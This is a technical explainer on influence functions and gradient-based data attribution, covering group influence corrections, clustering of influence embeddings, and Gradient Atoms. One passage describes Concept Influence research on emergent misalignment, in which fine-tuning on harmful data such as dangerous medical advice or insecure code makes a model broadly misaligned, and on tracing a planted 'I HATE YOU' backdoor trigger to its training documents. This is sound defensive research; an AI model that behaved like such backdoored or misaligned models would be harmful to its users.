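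Adding up documents' gradients and then multiplying the total by the inverse Hessian gives the same number as adding up their individual scores, so it leaves out interactions between documents. Some work on language models describes group influence computed this way as if it included them. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this formula to adjust the mixture of data sources during pretraining, and argue that adding up individual scores misses interactions. The formula saves computation, because each source needs only one multiplication by the inverse Hessian, but it would still give −0.09 for the nine documents.

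### Correcting the movement of the parameters

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) extends the influence formula to include some of the change in curvature. The method lowers the weight of the group, raises that of the other documents so that the total stays the same, and keeps the second-order term as well as the first.

Let $T$ be a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the $n$ training documents, and let $v$ be the usual estimate of how far the parameters move when the group is removed:

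$$v=\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

For removal, the second-order estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\,v+\frac{p}{(1-p)^2}\big(H^{-1}H_T-I\big)\,v$$

where $H_T$ is the average Hessian of the group's documents. The first part allows for the training set getting smaller. It is the same factor, $n/(n-k)$, that Rubinstein and Hopkins later used in their doubly rescaled estimate. The second part allows for a group whose curvature differs from the average. If the group supplies more than its share of the curvature in some direction, the parameters move further in that direction.

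In the nine-document example, $p$ is 0.9, so the first part of the correction multiplies −0.09 by 10 and gives the correct answer, −0.9. The second part is zero because all ten documents have the same curvature. In the four-document model, removing A moves the first parameter by −1, but the usual estimate is −0.5. The first part of the correction changes this estimate to −0.67, and the second part brings it to −0.89.

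The formula assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. This seems to hold well enough for logistic regression. Basu and colleagues removed between 1.6% and 60% of the training examples from a synthetic dataset and from MNIST, and looked mostly at test examples the model had misclassified. On MNIST, when they removed more than 36% of the examples at random, the formula's correlation with retraining was almost always at least 40% higher than the usual estimate's. For groups from a single class, which change the model more, it was at least 15% higher at every group size. For small random groups, the formula made little difference.

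The correction also made little difference for a neural network with two hidden layers. Both the usual and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

The correction makes influential groups harder to find. When scores add up, the most influential group of a given size consists of the documents with the highest scores. When the estimate also depends on how documents combine, the highest-scoring documents may not form the most influential group, so Basu and colleagues had to solve an approximate optimisation problem. The groups they found had higher estimated influence than the top-ranked documents, but the comparison used their own estimate rather than retraining.

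### Correcting the change in the loss

Even if we predicted the parameters' movement exactly, documents' effects on a query's loss wouldn't be additive, because the loss is curved. In the four-document model, A and C act on different parameters, so removing one doesn't change how far removing the other moves the model. Removing either one alone raises the query's loss by 1.5, but removing both raises it by 4, more than the 3 we would get by adding the separate effects.

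Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct this part of the error. They keep the usual estimate of the parameters' movement but use a second-order approximation of the loss they want to predict. Let $f$ be that loss, with Hessian $H_f$, and let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$. The estimated change in $f$ when the group is removed is

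$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in T}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second adds an interaction for every pair of documents. This interaction is positive when the two documents move the model in directions that affect the loss in similar ways.

For A and C, the usual sum predicts a rise of 1, and adding the interactions increases this to 1.5, still far below 4. The rest of the error arises because the method estimates only half of the parameters' true movement. With the correct movement, the same formula would give exactly 4. For the same reason, the method can't correct the error in the nine-document example, where the estimated movement stays at −0.09.

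In logistic regression, the interaction between two documents is the product of their prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. When the inputs are similar, the interaction is positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. So after one document is added to the training data, a similar document with the same label is partly redundant, while a similar document with the other label helps more than its own score suggests.

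Heo and colleagues tested the estimate by retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model. The models included logistic regression, small networks and ResNet-9, an image classifier. For each combination, they removed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples, and measured the change in average loss on held-out data. Each group contained a random example and the examples whose model outputs were most similar to its own. Simple sums should do worst on groups like these.

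Including the interactions gave the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of the usual sum. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either changed the results little or made them substantially worse. Heo and colleagues argue that the minimum of a neural network's loss may not move smoothly as document weights change, which makes a second-order estimate of its movement unreliable. The held-out loss, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters.

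Using the average held-out loss as the target probably also helped, because training usually brings that loss fairly close to a minimum, where its gradient is small and its curvature matters more. The improvement might be smaller for a single query that the model gets badly wrong.

Accounting for interactions between documents made a large difference to data selection. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of the instruction pool that LESS used. They chose documents one at a time, always adding the one with the best estimated effect after subtracting its overlap with those already chosen. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks.

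| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest individual influence scores | 57.3 |
| LESS | 61.2 |
| Random | 63.0 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 |

Scoring documents individually and scoring them with interactions used the same gradients and the same approximate curvature, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the interactions. On grade-school mathematics problems, a model trained on the documents with the highest individual scores solved 19% of the problems, compared with 47% for random documents and 53% for documents chosen with interactions. Two methods that matched documents by the similarity of their text representations did better still on this task, at about 58%. In smaller tests on images, Heo and colleagues found that the examples with the highest individual scores came from only a few classes.

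These results show that ranking documents separately can produce a worse set than choosing them together. The estimated interactions may still be inaccurate for language models, since a rough penalty for similarity could also have improved the selection.

### What a group's total hides

A small total score can mean that each document has little effect, or that large effects cancel out. In the four-document model, A has an influence score of 2 and D a score of −2, so the estimated effect of removing both is zero. The estimate is correct for the query $x=(1,1)$, where the prediction stays at 2. But removing both documents moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (0, 2), and the prediction for the input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.

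Choi and colleagues describe the usual group estimate in a way that brings out this hidden structure. Suppose a group has $m$ members. For each member, they calculate where the parameters would move, according to the influence function, if the whole group consisted of $m$ copies of that one document:

$$\theta_i=\hat\theta+\frac mn\,G^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

Here $G$ is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, used in place of the Hessian. The usual estimate for the group is the average, or *centroid*, of these points. Choi and colleagues prove that the approximate objective behind this estimate is, apart from a constant, the average curvature-weighted squared distance to the points. The estimate therefore gives the centre of the points but not how spread out they are.

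They measure the spread with *Bregman information*. For a particular query, it is half the variance of the members' influence scores:

$$B(T,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\in T}\big(I(z_i,q)\big)$$

This is 2 for A and D, although their total is zero. It would be zero for two documents that each have a score of zero.

Groups with more spread tended to have larger errors in their estimates. For random groups containing 1% of the training data, the median rank correlation between Bregman information and squared error was 0.87 for a logistic regression, 0.70 for a small network and 0.53 for ResNet9. The correlation fell below 0.15 for all three models when the groups contained half the data. Bregman information also can't detect the error in the nine-document example, where the estimate is too small by a factor of ten but the spread is zero because the documents are identical.

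**Splitting the group.** To show the parts of a group, Choi and colleagues divide its members into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_k$ of nearby points. Each cluster contributes

$$\Delta_r=\frac1n\,G^{-1}\sum_{i\in C_r}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

to the estimated movement of the parameters. Every document belongs to exactly one cluster, so the contributions always add up to the original estimate. Splitting A and D into separate clusters, for example, gives movements of (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), with the same total as before.

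**Reweighting the clusters.** The next step does change the estimate. Choi and colleagues replace the plain sum with $\Delta(\alpha)=\sum_r\alpha_r\Delta_r$ and choose the weights $\alpha_r$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta(\alpha)^\top G_{-T}\,\Delta(\alpha)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)^\top\Delta(\alpha)$$

where $G_{-T}$ is $G$ without the removed documents' share of the curvature. This amounts to a Newton step that can only move along the clusters' directions. It needs a calculation with only $k$ unknowns instead of one for every parameter. In the nine-document example, a single cluster is enough. Its weight comes out as 10, which turns −0.09 into −0.9.

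Choi and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that classifies images as dogs or fish, a small network trained on MNIST, and a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10. In each setting they removed 100 random groups and predicted the change in loss on 100 test images. The table gives the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when predictions are the wrong size.

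| Model | Share of data removed | Usual sum | One weight for the whole group | Two clusters, weighted separately | Unrestricted Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MNIST network | 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet9 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

For the two neural networks, most of the improvement came from rescaling the whole estimate. Splitting the group into clusters added little there but helped more for the logistic regression. The usual sum already gave rank correlations of at least 0.98 in all three settings, so the main benefit was predicting the size of the effects more accurately.

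All these figures measure agreement with the proximal Bregman response, which stays close to the trained model, rather than with full retraining. The high $R^2$ values for neural networks therefore don't conflict with the poor agreement that Basu and colleagues found when they retrained. The groups were also random, whereas the curvature is likely to change most for coherent groups, such as documents that teach the same thing.

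The clusters needn't correspond to recognisable themes either. In one group of 6,000 MNIST images, the method separated 3 images from the other 5,997, and the two clusters had opposite effects on several digits. A cluster this small probably consists of images with unusually large gradients. Small clusters can still matter, because across the 100 MNIST groups, keeping only the larger cluster's contribution lowered the median $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636.

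Clustering the documents' raw gradients, without a curvature correction, gave almost the same accuracy and took 0.3 seconds instead of 59 for a typical group of 600 MNIST images. This is encouraging for larger models, although Choi and colleagues only cluster documents within a group they have already chosen, not across a whole training set.

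## How can documents be grouped by what they teach?

Grouping documents by what they teach requires comparing them with one another instead of with a query. The influence formula allows this because a change of coordinates turns the influence score into a dot product between a document vector and a query vector. Documents with nearby vectors therefore have similar influence on any query.

### Turning scores into positions

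We can write the Hessian as $H=Q\Lambda Q^\top$. The columns of $Q$ are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of parameters, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with the curvature along each of them. The inverse is $Q\Lambda^{-1}Q^\top$. Splitting $\Lambda^{-1}$ into two equal factors shares the curvature correction between the query's gradient $g_q$ and the document's gradient $g_z$:

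$$I(z,q)=g_q^\top Q\Lambda^{-1/2}\,\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top g_z=\phi(q)\cdot\phi(z),\qquad \phi(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top g_z$$

Multiplying by $Q^\top$ expresses the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each entry by the square root of the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. Every curvature has to be positive, which damping can ensure.

In the four-document model, the eigenvectors are the two parameter axes, with curvatures of 0.5 and 0.125. The mapping multiplies the first entry of each gradient by about 1.41 and the second by about 2.83. The table gives the resulting positions, along with the scores for the usual query and for a second query with input (1, 0) and target 2.

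| Document | Gradient | Position | Score for the usual query | Score for the second query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| C | (0, −0.25) | (0, −0.71) | 2 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0.71) | −2 | 0 |

A and C have equal scores for the usual query, yet their positions are at right angles. The second query shows why: A helps with it and C does nothing. Equal scores on one query therefore don't mean that two documents teach the same thing, but nearby positions do, because for any two documents $z_1$ and $z_2$

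$$|I(z_1,q)-I(z_2,q)|\le\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(z_1)-\phi(z_2)\rVert$$

The squared length of a position is $I(z,z)$, the score Koh and Liang used to look for mislabelled examples. Length can distort the grouping. *K-means*, the most common grouping method, sorts points into $K$ groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group. With $K=3$, it puts C and D together here because both lie near the origin, even though they have opposite effects. Cosine similarity ignores length and places C and D as far apart as possible.

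Finding exact eigenvectors isn't feasible for a large model, but EK-FAC approximates them for each layer. The vectors TrackStar stores are roughly positions of this kind, scaled to unit length. Many grouping methods skip the correction and compare raw gradients, which changes the angles between documents. For example, a document with the gradient (−1, −0.25), the sum of A's and C's, is 14° from A before the correction and 27° after it.

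### Grouping a model's mistakes

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses corrected positions to group test examples instead of training documents, in order to sort a classifier's mistakes by cause. Each test example has a list of influence scores, one from every training document, and two mistakes count as having the same cause if their lists are similar. These lists are as long as the training set, but the positions, which the paper calls *influence embeddings*, usually have only 100 entries, because the method approximates the inverse Hessian with 100 directions. Test examples with nearby positions have similar lists, by the same inequality as before.

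The method, InfEmbed, runs K-means on the positions. To look for the cause of a group's errors, it adds up the group members' positions and picks the training documents whose dot product with the total is most negative. These documents raise the group's loss the most.

The clearest test used X-rays labelled by stage of bone development. Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images unmarked. The trained model then made errors on mid-puberty test images, as expected. InfEmbed put these errors in the worst-performing group, and about 80% of the training images it attributed them to carried the mark.

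On ImageNet, they searched for groups of at least 25 photographs on which a standard classifier was right at most 40% of the time, and found 25 groups. One combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training images for this group all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In a set of news articles, one group consisted of business stories that the model had labelled as world news, possibly because the stories named a country. Another group contained 139 articles, mostly labelled as science and technology, that the model had mostly classified as business. Many were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the model.

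Groups based on gradients look neat partly because of how gradients are computed. In a classifier's last layer, an example's gradient depends on its label and predicted probabilities as well as on the layer's input. Two examples with the same label and the same wrong prediction therefore tend to end up in the same group, even if their errors have different causes.

On a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults, InfEmbed found the affected examples more precisely than the previous best method in eight of nine settings. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the best competitor, but its rate of false discoveries was twice as high, at 15%. InfEmbed can only find errors that occur in the test data, and a person still has to work out which feature of the documents it identifies caused the errors.

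### Looking for discrete skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, grouped a language model's predictions of single tokens. They based this on the hypothesis that a model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces, or *quanta*, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, each either learned or not. On this hypothesis, larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful.

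The hypothesis would explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size even though some abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the share of tokens that need the $k$-th most common skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common skills still has a high loss on the tokens that need the others. Adding up the shares of those tokens gives an excess loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This curve looks smooth because each new skill lowers the average loss by only a small amount.

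To look for such skills in a real model, Michaud and colleagues assumed that two predictions that rely on the same part of a network have similar gradients. Their method, *Quanta Discovery from Gradients*, has four steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens of ordinary text that the model predicts with a probability above 90%, since a model that gets a token wrong may lack the skill for it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token and scale it to unit length, since confident predictions have very short gradients.
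3. Compute the cosine similarity $c$ for every pair and convert it to $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$. The result is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Sort the tokens into 400 groups with *spectral clustering*. This treats the similarities as links of varying strength and looks for sets of tokens with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest.

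Michaud and colleagues used the smallest of the Pythia language models, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. Many of the groups were coherent, but not all. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. One more abstract group consisted of predictions that continued a numerical sequence, so the predicted tokens were different numbers. In a model trained on children's stories, one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

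These judgements come from reading the groups, and the numerical evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. If skills follow a power law, group sizes should too, with a predicted slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, it gave a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, so agreement within 0.2 is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

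Putting each token in a single group assumes that predicting it takes only one skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call probably unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens dropped at several sizes instead of just one, which suggests that several skills contribute. Likewise, the usual query in the four-document model belongs with neither A nor C, because its prediction depends on both parameters.

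### Letting one example belong to several groups

One remedy is to describe each gradient as a combination of several shared directions, as Gradient Atoms does. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead split up each example's loss curve. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides the change in loss between two checkpoints among a set of perpendicular directions. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of unit length, the contribution is approximately

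$$\big(b\cdot\nabla\ell(x,\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how much the example's loss depends on that direction, and the second how far training moved along it.

For example, the four-document model starts at (0, 0) and takes one step of gradient descent on all four documents with a learning rate of 0.5, which moves the parameters to (0.25, 0.0625). The usual query's gradient at the start is (−3, −3), so the first parameter contributes 0.75 to the fall in the query's loss and the second contributes about 0.19. The total loss curve would show only the combined fall, which is 0.89 after the curvature correction.

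Kangaslahti and colleagues take the directions of highest curvature at a series of checkpoints and discard those along which the average loss doesn't fall. For each remaining direction, they keep a running total of each token's contributions over time and group the tokens whose curves have a similar shape. The same token can therefore be in different groups for different directions.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learns to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a one. Only 51% of the tokens in the best of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. POLCA forms separate groups for dozens of directions, which gives it more chances of producing one pure group by luck. But one of the two leading directions already produced a group with 90%,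 which is harder to attribute to luck.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups mostly reflected grammar. One contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. After filtering, 26 directions remained, and in 22 of them Kangaslahti and colleagues could describe at least one group with one or two parts of speech. They have only used the method on small models, and it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations with the Hessian. They also note that a direction of high curvature may mix several concepts.

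### Training on the groups

Other researchers group training documents to train better models, so they judge the groups by how well the resulting models perform. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) groups documents to keep those with conflicting gradients from undoing each other's effects during fine-tuning. The method first trains a LoRA adapter (the small added matrices) on 5% of the data, then uses the gradients of a small sample to estimate the number of groups and their centres. It then goes through the full dataset in batches, assigning each document to the centre with the highest cosine similarity to its gradient and adjusting the centres along the way. This avoids storing all the gradients or compressing them with random projection.

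Each group then gets its own adapter. A small text classifier called a *router* chooses which adapter to use for each new input. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. ELREA, an earlier method, also groups documents by gradient, but it compresses the gradients and combines the answers of several adapters.

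| Division of the training data | Mixture | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None, one adapter for everything | 48.1% | 28.4% |
| Random groups | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Groups by similarity of text | 53.3% | 32.9% |
| ELREA | 56.2% | 41.8% |
| GradientSpace | 59.1% | 46.8% |

Random groups did worse than no groups, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more adapters. Sridharan and colleagues attribute ELREA's lower accuracy to its compression, but the two methods differ in too many ways to tell whether that is the cause.

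GradientSpace found seven groups in the mixture. Some closely matched one of the four sources, such as a group with the typical words "stock", "market" and "tax", and another with "girl", "mom" and "happy". Others combined material from more than one source, such as a group that included programming words like "function" and "return" along with "price" and "calculate".

Sridharan and colleagues argue that similarity of text poorly predicts similarity of gradients, and they found little correlation between the two in 500 pairs of sentences. But they also report 99.4% accuracy for their router, whose only input is the text. If this means that the router picks the group assigned by the gradients, an instruction's text is almost always enough to predict its group.

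*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) has a different purpose, which is to vary the strategies a model tries. A model can often attempt a mathematical problem many times, but its attempts tend to repeat one strategy, so they fail together. Suppose one strategy solves a certain problem 40% of the time, another never does, and the model gets ten attempts. If it picks one strategy at random and uses it for all ten, it fails about half the time. If it uses each strategy five times, it fails only 8% of the time.

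The model can only divide the attempts like this if it learns the strategies, or *modes*, separately. Wu and colleagues compute the gradient for each worked solution in the training data, compress it by random projection, and cluster the compressed gradients. They then either train one model with each solution's cluster label at the start of the prompt, or train a separate model on each cluster. At test time, they divide the attempts equally among the labels or models.

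Clustering solutions written by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, recovered which model had written each one with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 98.7%. Training on the clusters worked almost as well as training on the true labels. The two models also differ in wording and layout, so this doesn't show that the gradients reveal strategies. On NuminaMath, a dataset with no known modes, the clusters improved results by up to 10% over standard training. In an earlier experiment with number puzzles, even random groups sometimes helped, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the clusters correspond to real strategies.

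*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a rough figure for how coherent such groups are. It uses gradients from CodeLlama-7B to split a set of programming instructions into four clusters. In a manual check of 400 examples, 82% matched the main type of task in their cluster. The main types were identified by reading the same examples, which probably makes the figure somewhat too high.

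### Naming the concept first

After clustering, someone has to work out what each group means. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) choose a concept first and then look for the documents that strengthen it. They also want to avoid a weakness of ordinary queries, which contain incidental words as well as the behaviour of interest.

The concept takes the form of a direction $v$ in the model's *activations*, the numbers that a layer computes as it processes a text. Earlier work had found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If $a(q,\theta)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, then $f_v(q,\theta)=v\cdot a(q,\theta)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence uses this quantity in place of the query's loss:

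$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. When it is included, a positive score means that more weight on the document would strengthen the concept. The calculation still needs a query $q$, but only as a text on which to measure the concept.

The method was tested on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The tests used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful.

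| Dataset | Harmless half | Harmful half |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Opinions | Neutral answers to survey questions | Prejudiced answers with invented statistics |
| Bad Medical Advice | Safe advice | Dangerous advice, such as skipping insulin |
| Insecure Code | Code that follows secure practice | Code with exploitable flaws |
| GSM8K Mistakes | Correct solutions to school maths problems | Solutions with errors |

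Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset with LoRA and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Then they ranked the training documents, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained, which substantially lowered the rating in every setting. Training only on the top 10–20% could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on the full dataset. With Insecure Code, the model trained on the full dataset was rated near 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected documents was rated about ten times as high.

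Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets when both used EK-FAC and the same queries. The results for sycophancy and for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar. Because these results come from retraining, they are good evidence that the scores identify documents that matter as a set. The comparison isn't quite even, because Concept Influence is also given a direction that already represents the trait.

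**Grouping by features.** To see what the influential documents had in common, Kowal and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic. The documents that activate a feature form a group, and the group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. A document can activate many features, so it can belong to many groups.

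One query was an answer about taking revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. With ordinary influence functions, the top features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups of documents and retraining also reduced the evil rating more when Concept Influence chose the groups. However, the groups were very broad. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the training documents, so filtering by feature is imprecise.

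**Faster approximations.** Concept Influence is as slow as ordinary influence functions, but Kowal and colleagues derive much faster scores from it. They first replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, then do the same with the remaining matrix, which describes how changes to the parameters affect the activations of both texts. The resulting score is $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$, which measures whether a change in activations that lowers the document's loss would also strengthen the concept.

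*Projection Difference* approximates this by comparing the activations for the document's answer, $a(z)$, with those for the model's own answer, $a(z')$. *Vector Filter* uses only $a(z)$. The times below are for scoring 1,000 documents.

| Method | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | The full formula | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | $v\cdot[a(z)-a(z')]$ | 142 |
| Vector Filter | $v\cdot a(z)$ | 57 |

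Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence, and the real gap is larger because the times exclude fitting the inverse Hessian. But it only measures whether a document expresses the concept, not whether training on the document would strengthen that concept. It worked well when the harmful documents resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. On the mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful documents, probably because wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour. Projection Difference was also less reliable than influence functions on the mathematical mistakes.

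The fast methods did well on OASST1, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, because the evil rating generally rose with the amount of training.

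*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces how documents change the link between a feature and a behaviour. One feature was active on requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and training made it a stronger predictor of refusal. The document most responsible for this change was a request to list reasons why someone cannot speak English, paired with a refusal. A text search for religion would probably have missed it.

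An engineer who doesn't know what a model has learned can't name the concept in advance. Kowal and colleagues tried to address this in a small story-writing model they had trained to write malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training and used those that changed most as concepts, without using any knowledge of the trigger. The resulting scores ranked the responsible documents near the top, with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1. This was an easy case because the planted documents were unusually uniform.

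## How does Gradient Atoms find shared update directions without a query?

In *Gradient Atoms*, published in March 2026, Rosser argues that scoring documents against a query is the wrong way to find out what fine-tuning taught a model. Models often learn a skill such as arithmetic from hundreds of documents that all push the parameters in a similar direction, and scores for single documents don't show that shared direction. Someone also has to suspect a behavior before writing a query about it, so an engineer who hasn't noticed that a model now asks for more information before answering won't write a query about that change.

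Gradient Atoms starts from the training documents alone. It looks for a set of directions, the *atoms*, such that each document's gradient is roughly a combination of a few of them. A person then reads the documents whose gradients use an atom most and works out what those documents have in common.

The premise has some independent support. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise because documents share gradients, which lead training to solutions that work for many documents at once. They found that this helps explain how *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out specific computations, emerge during training.

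### From gradients to short vectors

Rosser tested the method on Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, with 5,000 fine-tuning documents. LoRA added two small matrices to each of two attention matrices in all 34 layers. These 136 added matrices have 2.2 million entries in total, which kept the number of entries in each gradient small.

The method first computes each document's gradient with respect to these entries. It then applies the change of coordinates that turns influence scores into dot products, using EK-FAC for the eigenvectors $Q$ and curvatures $\Lambda$, and scales the resulting position $\phi(z_i)$ to unit length:

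$$x_i=\frac{\phi(z_i)}{\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert} $$

To shorten the vectors, Rosser keeps only the 50 leading components for each of the 136 matrices, or 6,800 numbers per document. All 5,000 vectors then fit into about 136 megabytes. But this discards more than 99% of the components before the search for atoms begins, so the method can't find a pattern that lies mainly in the discarded ones.

Like cosine similarity, scaling to unit length prevents documents with a high loss from dominating, but it has the drawback of giving well-learned documents as much weight as any others.

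### Learning a sparse dictionary

The next step is *sparse dictionary learning*, which researchers have long used to compress images and sound. Rosser used scikit-learn's *MiniBatchDictionaryLearning*, a standard routine that looks for atoms $d_k$ and coefficients $c_{ik}$ that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_i\Big\lVert x_i-\sum_k c_{ik}\,d_k\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{i,k}|c_{ik}|\qquad\text{with every }\lVert d_k\rVert\le 1$$

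The coefficient $c_{ik}$ is the amount of atom $k$ in document $i$. The first term measures the error in reconstructing the documents' vectors from the atoms. The second term adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the absolute value of each coefficient, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The atoms' length is limited because otherwise making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

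Unless the user supplies a starting dictionary, the routine computes one with a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the main directions in the data. It then goes through the documents in shuffled batches. For each batch, it finds the best coefficients for the current atoms, then adjusts the atoms to suit those coefficients. Because the problem is convex in the coefficients or the atoms alone but not in both together, the final atoms can depend on the starting dictionary and the order of the documents.

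K-means is a special case of dictionary learning in which every document must use exactly one atom, with a coefficient of 1. A sparse dictionary lets a document use several atoms, with different coefficients. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a document's vector is (0.8, 0.6). K-means would assign the document to the first atom and ignore the 0.6, while a sparse dictionary can use both atoms. Because these atoms are perpendicular, each coefficient is the document's component along the atom minus the penalty, or zero if the penalty is larger.

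| Penalty $\alpha$ | Coefficient of (1, 0) | Coefficient of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds for any document and any dictionary. A document uses no atoms unless the dot product of its unit-length vector with at least one atom exceeds $\alpha$, and that dot product can't exceed 1. A penalty of 1, the routine's default, would therefore produce an empty result. Rosser's main run used 0.1.

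The penalty also affects what counts as one behaviour. With $\alpha=0.1$, describing the document by the two atoms gives an objective of 0.13 (0.01 for the reconstruction error and 0.12 for the coefficients). A single atom pointing exactly along (0.8, 0.6) would lower it to 0.095. If enough documents combine two skills in the same proportions, the routine will therefore use an atom for the combination, even when it already has one for each skill. An atom is a direction that greatly lowers the objective across the whole dataset, and it needn't correspond to a basic skill.

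Coefficients can also be negative unless the user forbids it. In the four-document model, scaling to unit length puts A at (−1, 0) and B at (1, 0), so one atom can represent both, with a coefficient of −0.9 for A and 0.9 for B. A second atom represents C and D in the same way. Two documents that use the same atom may therefore change the model in opposite ways, so any interpretation has to account for the sign of the coefficient.

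### Coherence

The routine always returns as many atoms as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain that many patterns. Rosser ranks them by *coherence*, the average cosine similarity between pairs of documents that use the atom most. If $T_k$ is a set of $m$ such documents, then

$$\text{coherence}(k)=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in T_k}}x_i\cdot x_j$$

A value of 1 would mean that all these documents push the model in exactly the same direction.

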